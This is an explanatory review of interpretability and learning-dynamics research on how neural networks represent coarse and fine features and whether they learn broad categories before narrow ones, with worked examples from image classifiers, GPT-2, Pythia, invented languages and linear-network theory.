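# Coarse and fine features in neural networks: how levels of detail arise during training

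## What makes one feature coarser than another?

Artificial neural networks learn from examples to perform tasks such as classifying images or predicting text, and in doing so they learn to distinguish categories of very different breadth. A network trained on photographs can separate animals from vehicles, birds from other animals, and canaries from other birds. Researchers call these learned properties "features" and describe them as coarse or fine according to how much they cover. But researchers use "coarse" in several different senses, and the answers to whether networks learn coarse features first and what happens to fine detail that a task does not require depend on which sense is meant.

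### Activations, training and probes

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In the notation of *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a layer maps a vector x to σ(Wx + b). It multiplies x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every coordinate. One common choice of σ, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of the result is a neuron, and its value on a given input is that neuron's activation. For each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, the activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in an n-dimensional activation space.

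The weights start as random numbers, and training improves them by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples (the loss), calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. By comparing checkpoints, a researcher can study when a network learned a distinction.

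Researchers usually test whether a network represents a distinction by training a probe, a simple classifier, on its activations. In Levine's example, a researcher pauses a language model after the words "The keys on the table", takes the activation vector h, and looks for a vector ℓ and a threshold c such that ℓ·h exceeds c when the subject of the sentence is plural. A probe that succeeds on new sentences shows that the activations carry grammatical number, but not that the model uses it. Levine stresses that showing use requires an intervention, such as overwriting the relevant component of the activation with its value from another sentence and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Running a probe on checkpoints from training therefore shows when a distinction becomes readable from the activations, but the network may begin to rely on it later or never.

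### Features as directions

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use the word "feature" in two related ways. It can mean a property of the data, such as whether an image shows a bird, or whatever inside the network represents that property. We know from the data that canaries are birds, but experiments have to establish whether the network's components for canaries and birds are related in the same way.

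Features are hard to define even as properties of the data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network learns before people do. The paper tentatively settles on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, what counts as a feature also depends on the size of the network, so there is no fixed list of fine features.

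The common working assumption about features inside the network is the linear representation hypothesis, or direction hypothesis, under which each feature i has a direction Wᵢ in activation space. When several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is then x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The network's architecture also supports the hypothesis, since a neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer and can therefore pick up a feature stored as a direction in a single step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats storing features linearly and reading them linearly as separate assumptions, because crowding many directions together limits how precisely the next layer can read any one of them.

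Researchers disagree about how much of a network fits this picture. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are, and lists counterexamples to the strong version. For example, language models place the days of the week around a circle, which suits a repeating cycle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, the standard architecture for language models, though directions do approximate some human-interpretable features over a useful range. Any result about broad and narrow directions therefore applies only where directions approximate features well.

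### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles, but networks appear to represent many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by using more feature directions than they have dimensions and tolerating some overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea by storing three colours in a plane. Red is the vector (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red with only red, at one third of full strength, lands at (1/3, 0). A salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue lands there too, so the point doesn't determine which colour was stored. If at most two of the three colours are ever present together, each point corresponds to only one mixture, but this rules out salmon and white,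 which need all three.

When features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Higher dimensions leave more room for this, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed the effect of sparsity in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon overlap modestly, so when two of them are active at strength 1, reading off either one returns 1.31 instead of 1.

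A narrow feature is active on no more inputs than a broad one that contains it, so this experiment suggests that narrow features are comparatively easy to store in superposition. But the features in the toy network were active independently of one another, unlike "canary" and "animal".

Because one neuron takes part in many overlapping features, single neurons are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for separating the overlap. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on activation vectors recorded from the network under study. Given an activation vector y, it computes a long list of coefficients z₁, …, zₘ, most of them zero, and rebuilds y as the weighted sum ŷ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ of learned directions of unit length. Training minimises

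‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|),

where the squared distance is the reconstruction error and the remaining term is a sparsity penalty on the use of many directions at once. The learned set of directions is the dictionary, and each entry, together with its activation on a given input, is a latent. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, latents of this sort include one for words beginning with "w". The researcher fixes the dictionary size m and the penalty weight λ in advance.

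Levine asks whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that merely make the activations easier to describe. Mathematicians have proved that a dictionary of this kind is essentially unique when the coefficients are exactly sparse and their combinations well spread. Features in real networks violate this condition because they occur together. Nested categories are the clearest example, since every canary is also a bird and an animal. If "animal" and "bird" have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of only √2 λ, or about 1.4λ. The penalty therefore favours a blended latent, regardless of whether the network uses the two features separately.

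### Granularity as inclusion

The granularity of a feature is how broad or narrow a set of inputs it picks out. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact way to compare attributes of words. If Y(w) is the set of words that have attribute w, then z is subordinate to w when Y(z) is contained in Y(w). The same definition works for inputs of any kind. For example, "animal" is coarser than "bird" because every bird input is an animal input. Many pairs of features have no order. "Bird" and "lives in water" overlap, but neither contains the other, so neither is a subcategory of the other even if one picks out more inputs.

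Park and colleagues also point out that a coarse direction must leave finer distinctions unchanged. Pushing a model's activation along the "animal" direction should raise the probability of animals without changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird". If those odds changed, the direction would mix a coarse feature with a finer one.

Concepts can also be compared by their attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses the idea, from a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis, that a concept is a set of instances paired with the attributes they share. For example, if birds fly, have feathers and lay eggs, eagles do all of that and also hunt. More attributes mean fewer instances, so moving to a coarser concept means dropping attributes. This is a simple case of coarse-graining, because the new description has fewer variables and no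 longer distinguishes an eagle from a sparrow.

Inclusion alone does not make a sensible category, as Park acknowledged on the web forum LessWrong. For example, {dog, sandwich, running} is a subset of {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. When his group built random nested sets like these, the directions showed the same right angles they had found for real categories, so the right angles alone are not evidence that a category is meaningful. Activations also vary in degree. Xiong counts an attribute as present when the activation's projection on its direction passes a threshold. Raising the threshold shrinks the set, so the same direction can be broad or narrow depending on the threshold chosen.

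Theories of learning often rank patterns by size instead, using the singular value decomposition. It splits any table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns, or modes. Each mode pairs a set of weights on the rows with a set of weights on the columns, and its singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for. Take four living things and seven properties:

| | grows | moves | has roots | sings | has gills | has needles | has petals |
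|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| pine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tulip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The largest mode, with singular value √7, weights all four rows equally. The contrast between the animals and the plants is second, at √3. The contrasts between robin and trout and between pine and tulip tie for last, at 1. The modes here run from coarse to fine, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports the same order in word embeddings, where successive principal components (the modes of a table after centring) split a taxonomy of English words first into broad branches and then into narrower ones. The algebra doesn't guarantee this order, because singular values rank modes by how much variation they carry, which often but not always goes with breadth.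 If the pine and the tulip had twenty private properties each, the contrast between them would move up to second place.

### Hierarchies in the data

Defining coarseness by inclusion works for a taxonomy, but data can have levels in other ways. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish three, and a dataset may have all, some or none of them.

A single input can have parts and subparts, as a sentence has phrases made of words and a picture of a car has wheels with spokes. Grammars that repeatedly expand one symbol into several generate artificial data with this structure. A collection of inputs can also divide into groups and subgroups, such as animals, birds and canaries. Finally, the target function, the rule that links inputs to correct answers, can have simple and complex terms. With inputs that take the values +1 and −1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is a staircase, because each term multiplies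 the previous one by a new variable. A learner that has found the short terms can build on them to find the longer ones.

These hierarchies can disagree about which of two features is coarser. A wheel is part of a car, so it is the finer feature in a hierarchy of parts. But if every car picture shows a wheel, and some bicycle pictures do too, then the pictures with wheels include all the pictures with cars and more, so "contains a wheel" is the coarser feature by inclusion. Inclusion cannot rank the terms of the staircase. Over all combinations of inputs, x₁ and x₁x₂x₃ each equal +1 exactly half the time, and neither term's set of +1 inputs contains the other's. The terms differ in how many variables a learner has to combine.

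### What "coarse to fine" can refer to

The claim that coarse features come first depends on both what counts as coarse and which order is meant. The order could be training time, with earlier checkpoints distinguishing animals from plants and later ones distinguishing robins from trout. It could also be depth, the sequence of layers that a single input passes through. Features can go from coarse to fine in one order and from fine to coarse in the other. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention neurons that detect curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Small local patterns therefore come first in depth, even if the same network learned broad categories first in training.

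When researchers train SAEs with larger dictionaries on the same activations, a latent for scientists may split into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, an effect known as feature splitting. Dictionary size therefore orders features from coarse to fine, but this ordering comes from the SAE, since the network itself is unchanged. In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the noise level provides the ordering. Heavy noise wipes out texture but leaves overall composition, so generation settles the composition first. Designers set the sequence of noise levels, but the network learns how to represent an image at each level.

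Greenspan and colleagues don't expect any single ordering to be the right one, and they warn that the hierarchy a language model learns need not match a ranking of its modes by size. They argue that networks learn features at several levels of granularity, reflecting the structure of natural data, and that one might therefore coarse-grain away the information that is irrelevant at a chosen scale. They take the idea from renormalization, the methods physicists use to derive coarse descriptions from fine ones, but they don't claim that networks meet its strict physical conditions. The second claim may not follow from the first, because a network can have both broad and narrow features, and a narrow one can still determine an important output. What counts as irrelevant also depends on which behaviour must be preserved and how much error is acceptable. The difference between a canary and a robin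 can be discarded when the task is to tell animals from vehicles, but not when it is to name the bird.

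## Do networks learn broad categories before narrow ones?

The question is whether networks learn to separate broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, earlier in training than the narrower categories within them, such as robins and canaries. Researchers have tested this by comparing checkpoints of image classifiers, language models trained on ordinary text, and tiny models trained on invented languages. Most report that broad distinctions come first. But broad categories are easier to separate on almost any measure, so they would appear to be learned first even in a network with no tendency to learn them early. The experiments differ a good deal in how well they account for this.

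### The head start of a broad category

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues gave an early report of the effect in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017). They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. These classes are the lowest branches of a tree of concepts in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), they tabulated which classes the network mistook for which. When they sorted this confusion matrix by similarity, large blocks of errors were visible after a single epoch. The network confused natural objects with one another and artifacts with one another, but it confused natural objects with artifacts much less often. Smaller blocks appeared within the large ones after the second epoch, and by the end of training most remaining mistakes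 fell within narrow groups.

Random mistakes would spread evenly over the matrix, so the blocks reflect something the network had learned. They don't show how much earlier it learned the broad split, because accuracy on broad groups starts much higher. Suppose we sort the 1,000 classes into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and a network names 20% of photographs correctly and guesses at random on the rest. A random guess lands in the right group with probability 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080², or about 0.44, so the network's accuracy on the three groups is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.44, or about 55%. If it later names 79% correctly and still guesses on the rest, its group accuracy is 88%. At the early checkpoint it had therefore reached 62% of its final group accuracy but only 25% of its final class accuracy, even though it had learned nothing about the groups.

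The higher chance level is part of the advantage of broad categories. The network also has fewer of them to choose among, and each has more training examples.

### Real groups against random groups

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) designed a control for this. They trained classifiers on the 1,000 ImageNet classes without any information about groups. At each epoch, they looked up the WordNet group of each class the network predicted. They also sorted the same classes at random into three groups of the same sizes as the WordNet groups (522, 398 and 80). The random groups have the same chance level, the same number of alternatives and nearly the same number of images as the real ones, but their classes are not grouped by meaning.

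ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, reached 95% of its final accuracy after 6 epochs on the real groups and 64 epochs on the random groups. This threshold was higher for the real groups, because final accuracy was 97.7% on them and 87.6% on the random ones. Malashin and colleagues also saw accuracy rise faster on the real groups in three other architectures, including a vision transformer.

They repeated the comparison within the animals, dividing them into more and more groups. The table gives the number of epochs that ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy.

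| Number of animal groups | Random groups | WordNet groups | Random ÷ WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 96 | 12 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 105 | 13 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 109 | 20 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 114 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 114 | 48 | 2.4 |

The column for random groups shows how large the confound is. Reducing the number of random groups from 18 to 2 cuts the wait from 114 epochs to 46, so a study that only compared broad accuracy with narrow accuracy would find a sizeable lead for broad categories even if the categories were meaningless. WordNet groups took less time than the same number of random groups, about an eighth as long with two groups and a little under half as long with 18. Beyond four groups, this advantage shrinks as the categories narrow, which is what one would expect if networks learn broad distinctions first.

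Malashin and colleagues had merged some WordNet branches by hand to balance the group sizes, but the result also held without merging. With 72 unmerged groups, ResNet-50 needed 31 epochs for the real groups and 114 for the random ones. The network also continues to learn the broad categories after it starts on the narrow ones. Most of the improvement on the three top groups came in the first 10 to 20 epochs, but their accuracy continued to rise slowly until the end of training.

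The random groups do not control for visual similarity, and probably cannot. Dogs look like other dogs, so a network that misclassifies a terrier will often label it as another breed, which still counts as the right group. One could restate the finding as "early mistakes fall between similar classes". That is still a coarse-to-fine order in what the network can distinguish, but it doesn't establish that the network has a separate direction for "animal".

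The activations give some further evidence. Malashin and colleagues measured the distances between classes in each layer and correlated them with distances in WordNet. In the top layers the correlation rose steeply over the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 midway through training, and then declined. The decline fits a known late stage of classifier training, in which the network pushes all classes equally far apart and so erases the relations between them.

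The effect also appeared, though more weakly, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. It also appeared on DBpedia, a collection of texts in 14 topics, but there the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. That experiment shows the order in which a trained model adapts to a new task, which may differ from the order in which it first learned the distinctions.

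The broad-to-narrow order can be less clear at the very start of training. *The Confusion is Real* (2026), a study of confusion matrices, followed a ResNet-50 from the first epoch, when its accuracy was 3.14%. The study reports that a large share of the network's wrong answers at that point fell into a few classes, partly because of the order in which the training images happened to arrive. Groups of related classes emerged later.

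In ResNet-50, at least, broad categories don't come first simply because early layers train first or because the network learns coarse image content first. Alsallakh and colleagues raised the possibility that early layers may be responsible when they found that AlexNet's early layers settled within the first two epochs and could separate broad groups almost as well as the output layer could. Malashin and colleagues tested this explanation by training probes on every level of ResNet-50 at several checkpoints. The higher layers did better on both broad and narrow categories, and no intermediate layer came close to the top one even on the three broadest groups. Malashin and colleagues also tested whether networks recognise broad groups from the blurry, large-scale content of an image and narrow ones from fine detail. Early in training, accuracy on the broad groups depended on fine detail at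 least as much as accuracy on single classes did.

### Verb classes in GPT-2

Language models aren't trained to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, so researchers need a different measure. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) took their question from research on child language. On one account, children learn abstract patterns early and apply them to whole classes of words. On another, they first store individual examples ("exemplars"), and the classes emerge gradually as they draw analogies between them.

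Jian and Manning looked for the same two patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using 450 checkpoints from a training run of 400,000 steps. They compared verbs by the nouns the model predicted after them. The next noun should be a recipient after "She gave the book to the" and a place after "She walked to the", although both end in the same two words. They gathered real sentences for 35 verbs of giving (datives) and 36 verbs of motion, cut each sentence off just before the noun, and averaged the model's predictions for each verb. They also compared two classes that take "with", reciprocal verbs like "meet" and "speak" and verbs like "spray" and "load".

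The distance between two verbs is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their predictions. If P and Q are the two probability distributions over the next token (a word or piece of a word) and M = (P + Q)/2 is their average, then

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/M(x)],

where the sums run over all tokens x. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and log 2 when they have no token in common. If each verb gives half its probability to one shared noun and half to a noun of its own, the divergence is half the maximum. This avoids the problem of chance level, because two verbs that the model treats alike have a divergence of zero whether or not they belong to the same class.

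Jian and Manning measured item-level learning by the average divergence between verbs of the same class, and class-level learning by the number of verbs that diverged significantly more from the other class than from their own. Datives and motion verbs separated as classes 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ. In the other pair of classes, both changes began at the same time. The divergence between classes peaked at about step 3,000 in the first pair and step 1,000 in the second, while verbs within a class kept diverging until training ended.

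A lead of 50 steps in 400,000 is slight and may be an artifact of the measures. The class measure is a statistical test that pools dozens of comparisons, so it can detect a tiny but consistent difference while the average within a class still looks flat. The later part of training is stronger evidence that broad categories come first, since the distinction between classes stopped growing early while the distinctions between single verbs kept growing. There is also evidence against the reverse order, since neither pair showed verbs of the same class separating from one another before the classes did.

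Jian and Manning tested whether the text itself could have produced this order, whatever the learner, by building a learner that only stores examples. For each verb, it counts the words that occur nearby in GPT-2's training text, with more text standing in for more training. Verbs in this baseline differed most at first, when each had been seen with only a few words, largely by chance, and became more similar as the counts grew. The dative and motion classes became distinct only after that. The comparison rules out the simplest exemplar account, in which a model tallies the words it has seen with each verb and the classes emerge from the tallies. It doesn't rule out a learner that stores examples and generalises from similar ones straight away, because in the baseline what is counted for one verb has no effect on any other.

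Jian and Manning also studied two grammatical patterns. The first was transitivity, the difference between verbs that need an object and verbs that don't. For transitivity, behaviour common to the class appeared as soon as any difference between individual sentences did. The second was the relative clause, as in "the person that they sold the land to", where the noun that "to" needs has moved to the front. GPT-2 generalised this pattern across each verb class at once, but not across all verbs. It began to treat relative clauses differently from ordinary ones at about step 950 for reciprocal verbs, but only at about step 1,900 for datives. If it had learned the broad category "relative clause" first, both should have changed together. Jian and Manning confirmed the main pattern in three training runs, though all used one architecture and one language.

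### An invented language with three levels

The verb classes offer only two levels, the class and the verb. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, built a language with three levels. Each sentence has one word from each of four 40-word categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. N, P and Q divide into halves of 20 words, and a sentence that takes its N from the first half must take its P and Q from the first half too. P and Q divide again into quarters of 10 words, and each quarter of P allows only the matching quarter of Q. A filler word before or after the sentence keeps the model from relying on fixed positions.

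They trained a one-layer transformer on this language, using four numbers to represent each word, and saved it every 1,000 steps. By step 24,000 its word vectors had formed clusters for the categories P and Q, with no structure inside them. The halves were distinct by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000.

Wang and colleagues then trained one hundred models from different random starting weights. They gave each model the first three words of new sentences and added up the probability it assigned to the correct category, half and quarter of Q. The three averages rose in the expected order, but part of that order was guaranteed. A quarter lies inside its half and the half inside the category, so the sum for the quarter can never exceed the sum for the half. The order of the curves is therefore uninformative, but the size of the gaps between them is informative. A model that has learned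 only to expect some word from Q, and spreads its probability evenly, scores 1 on the category, 0.5 on the half and 0.25 on the quarter, while a model that went straight to the right quarter would score 1 on all three.

A ranking from one of the models is better evidence. At step 15,000, for sentence beginnings that allow only a quarter of the words in Q, the model's 40 most probable next words were exactly the 40 words of Q, but it ranked some that had never followed such a beginning above others that regularly did. The measure does not force this result. The ranking shows that the model had learned the broad category and applied it too widely, while making no comparable mistake with words from N or P.

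Wang and colleagues found the same gradient when they rearranged M, N and P in six ways, training ten models on each arrangement. But every sentence in the language gives evidence that Q follows P, while only a quarter of the sentences give evidence about any one pairing of quarters. Broader patterns therefore have more evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of breadth from the effect of the amount of evidence. The model also has little room to store details, because it has only four numbers per word.

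### Word categories in Pythia

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest set of categories for a language model trained on natural text. He and colleagues studied the unembedding matrix in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. This is the model's last matrix. It has one row per token, and the product of that row with the final activation vector is the token's score. At 32 checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model, they trained probes to recognise from a token's row whether the token belonged to one of 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals.

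He and colleagues controlled thoroughly for the possibility that the task was easy. They scored each probe by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members, so that guessing gives 50% however small the category. They also compared the probes with others trained on surface properties, such as a token's frequency and length, and with probes for random sets of tokens matched on such properties. Median accuracy rose from 49.9% before training to 87.4% at the end. All 35 categories became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000, within the first 0.7% of training, and by step 1,000 all of them beat the random sets. When variants like "dog" and "Dog" were kept from appearing in both the training and the test data, one category dropped out.

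The experiment can't show whether broader categories become decodable earlier, because none of its 35 categories contains another. The categories are side by side in WordNet, and He and colleagues assigned each word to at most one. Some categories have more words than others, but an effect of size would be hard to interpret because a probe also learns better from more words. The onsets also vary little, with 19 of the 35 categories sharing an onset at step 256 and only four checkpoints in the whole interval. The experiment shows that broad word categories arise very early, but showing that they arise before narrow ones would require nested pairs such as "animal" and "bird".

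A model can also represent a distinction before its outputs express it, which complicates the dates in other studies. By step 512, a probe on the final activations of the largest Pythia model that He and colleagues tested could identify almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance, because the unembedding matrix lagged behind the activations it takes as input. Jian and Manning calculated their divergences from GPT-2's outputs, so their dates show when the model began to express a distinction, which it may have represented earlier. If the lag differs between broad and narrow distinctions, it could create or hide a lead of 50 steps.

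### Common patterns and rare facts

Of the advantages broad categories have, the amount of evidence is the one these experiments control least. Studies of how models learn facts show why it matters. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained on biographies of many individuals first learned how common each answer was, such as what share of people came from each city, and performed as well as a model can without knowing anything about particular individuals. They then stalled before beginning to learn who came from where. The stall lasted longer when the population was larger and each person therefore appeared less often. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that during a similar stall, models relied on the wording of the sentence template, which they had already learned, while what they had learned about the names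 had barely changed from its starting point.

Learning about people in general before particular people is a coarse-to-fine order. But frequency alone might explain it, because each biography carries information about the population and only a few concern any one person. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) derives a learning order for simplified networks from how strongly each pattern is present in the data. On that view, frequency would be part of the mechanism, and controlling for it would remove some of the effect.

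Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, controlled the frequencies directly. They invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching, in which entities on the same branch shared properties. They mixed sentences about these entities into the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family of models. Within each level of the tree, every pairing of entity and property appeared equally often. They also taught the models an extra property of one entity and tested whether that property became more probable for the entity's nearest neighbour, which had never appeared with it. For comparison, they tested the same neighbour with properties taught about more distant entities.

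All of these probabilities rose during training and then separated. The facts that the model had seen remained the most probable, followed by inferences from the near neighbour and then inferences from distant entities. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the common properties, the difference between near and distant disappeared, so the models had been using the categories. But the models did not learn about categories before individuals. This is only weak evidence against a coarse-to-fine order, because the models had direct evidence for the facts and only indirect evidence for the inferences.

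Sobotka and colleagues found that, with the same data, larger Pythia models memorised individual facts faster but generalised along the tree more slowly. They suggest that a large model can store each fact separately before it gains anything from grouping them, whereas a small one has to group early. In the image experiments, by contrast, the larger network had a greater lead for broad categories. With 72 groups, ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18 both took 31 epochs to learn the real groups, but ResNet-50 took 114 epochs to learn the random ones, against 88 for ResNet-18. The two studies measured different things, and neither covered anything close to the size range of current models. GPT-2 small and Wang's four-number transformer are both small, and if Sobotka and colleagues are right about the cause, the order seen in them may weaken in language models with more room to memorise.

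## Why would broad distinctions be learned first?

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli offer an explanation for why broad distinctions are learned first, based on a network simple enough to solve exactly. Trained by gradient descent, this network learns the patterns in its data one after another, starting with those that account for the most variation. In data with a tree-like structure, those are the broad distinctions.

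### Growth in a two-layer linear network

The network has two layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. Its input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output W₂W₁x predicts the item's properties. The product of two matrices is a matrix, so a single layer could compute anything this network can, and the second layer changes only how the network learns.

Training reduces the squared error between the predicted properties and the true ones, y. If the learning rate is small, the network sees many examples before its weights change much, so only averages over the data matter. The important average is the matrix C, the mean of yxᵀ, which records how strongly each property goes with each item. When the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, the weights change according to

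τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

where t counts passes through the data and the learning rate sets the constant τ. The bracket holds the associations that the network has yet to learn. Each layer's change also contains the other layer as a factor, so each learns slowly while the other is small.

The singular value decomposition splits C into modes. If the weights start small, the equations separate almost completely into one pair for each mode. Let c be the strength with which the first layer transmits a mode, d the strength with which the second does, and s the mode's singular value. Then

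τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd).

Small starting weights make c and d roughly equal, so the mode's total strength a = cd follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is tiny, its growth is proportional to its size, like compound interest at a rate of 2s/τ. As a approaches s, the growth dies away. The full solution, starting from a₀, is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

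If a mode starts at strength ε and counts as learned when it comes within ε of s, the time it needs is

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the time needed to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its singular value. All modes start at about the same tiny strength, but a mode with twice the singular value compounds at twice the rate.

In a network with a single layer, the growth rate of a mode's strength b depends only on the remaining error: τ db/dt = s − b, where s is the mode's singular value. Starting from zero, the strength grows as b = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)). The exponent doesn't contain s, so at any moment every mode has reached the same fraction of its final strength.

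### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

The paper's appendix applies this to a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Their seven properties follow the same pattern as in the earlier table of robin, trout, pine and tulip, so each species has one property of its own and the singular values are again √7, √3, 1 and 1. With the table as C and ε = 0.01, the learning times are as follows.

| Mode | Singular value | Two layers | One layer |
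|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | √7 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary against salmon, and oak against rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

The two-layer network learns the average living thing first, then the difference between animals and plants, and then the individual species. The single-layer network has no such order. Its weak modes finish slightly earlier only because a fixed margin of 0.01 is a larger fraction of a small value.

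Smaller starting weights lengthen the time between stages. The gap between learning "animal or plant" and learning "canary or salmon" grows from 1.6τ to 3.6τ with ε = 0.0001, the starting strength in the paper's simulation. As the starting weights approach zero, each transition becomes very brief compared with the wait before it.

Learning the distinctions at different times also produces temporary errors. The modes for living things in general and for animals both raise the prediction that a salmon can fly, because one of the two animals, the canary, can. The network corrects this error only when it later learns the contrast between canary and salmon. With ε = 0.01, the predicted value rises to about 0.3 at 1.8τ before falling back to zero. In a single-layer network that starts from zero, the value stays at zero throughout training. Wang and colleagues' transformer made a comparable mistake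 in the invented language, applying a broad word category too widely before it had learned the narrower ones.

Now suppose that each species has nine properties of its own instead of one. The singular value of the animal–plant contrast rises to √11 and that of the canary–salmon contrast to 3, so the network learns them at 1.75τ and 1.90τ. The broad distinction's lead shrinks from 1.6τ to 0.15τ, even though the categories contain the same species as before. If only the oak and the rose have many properties of their own, say twenty each, the network learns to tell them apart by 1.4τ but still needs 4.6τ for the canary and the salmon, although the two contrasts are equally narrow. The network learns distinctions in order of how much variation they explain, and breadth matters only by contributing to that.

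GPT-2's verb classes separated only 50 steps before the verbs within them. That would fit a case where two modes are almost equally strong, but such a small lead could have other causes.

### Data with a tree structure

Saxe and colleagues proved that broad distinctions come first for a family of datasets that they generated by imitating evolution. Each property starts at the root of a tree as +1 or −1 and passes down the branches, with the same small chance of flipping sign on each branch. The items are at the tips, so two items with a recent common ancestor agree on most properties.

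Let qₖ be the average similarity of two items whose last common ancestor is at level k, counting down from the root, and let Mₖ be the number of nodes at that level. The singular value of a distinction between neighbouring groups at level l satisfies

sₗ² ∝ (qₗ − qₗ₋₁)/Mₗ + (qₗ₊₁ − qₗ)/Mₗ₊₁ + …,

where the sum continues down to the individual items. Every term is positive, because items with a more recent common ancestor are more alike. Moving down a level removes a term, so finer distinctions always have smaller singular values and the network learns them later.

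For example, suppose three rounds of two-way branching produce eight items, with a 15% chance of a flip on each branch. Ignoring the logarithm, the middle distinctions take about 1.2 times as long to learn as the broadest one, and the finest take 1.7 times as long. The delays are longer when each category has many subcategories, and the learning time is then roughly proportional to √(Mₗ/(qₗ − qₗ₋₁)). If every category has ten subcategories and similarity rises by equal steps, each level takes about three times as long as the one above it.

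The order of learning can change if sibling categories have opposite properties, which cannot happen in this evolutionary model. For regular trees in general, the squared singular value of a distinction is the sum of an item's similarities to all members of its own category, including itself, minus the sum of its similarities to all members of one sibling category. Negative similarity between siblings therefore raises this value for the distinction between them, lowers it for the broader distinctions above and leaves it unchanged for the narrower ones below.

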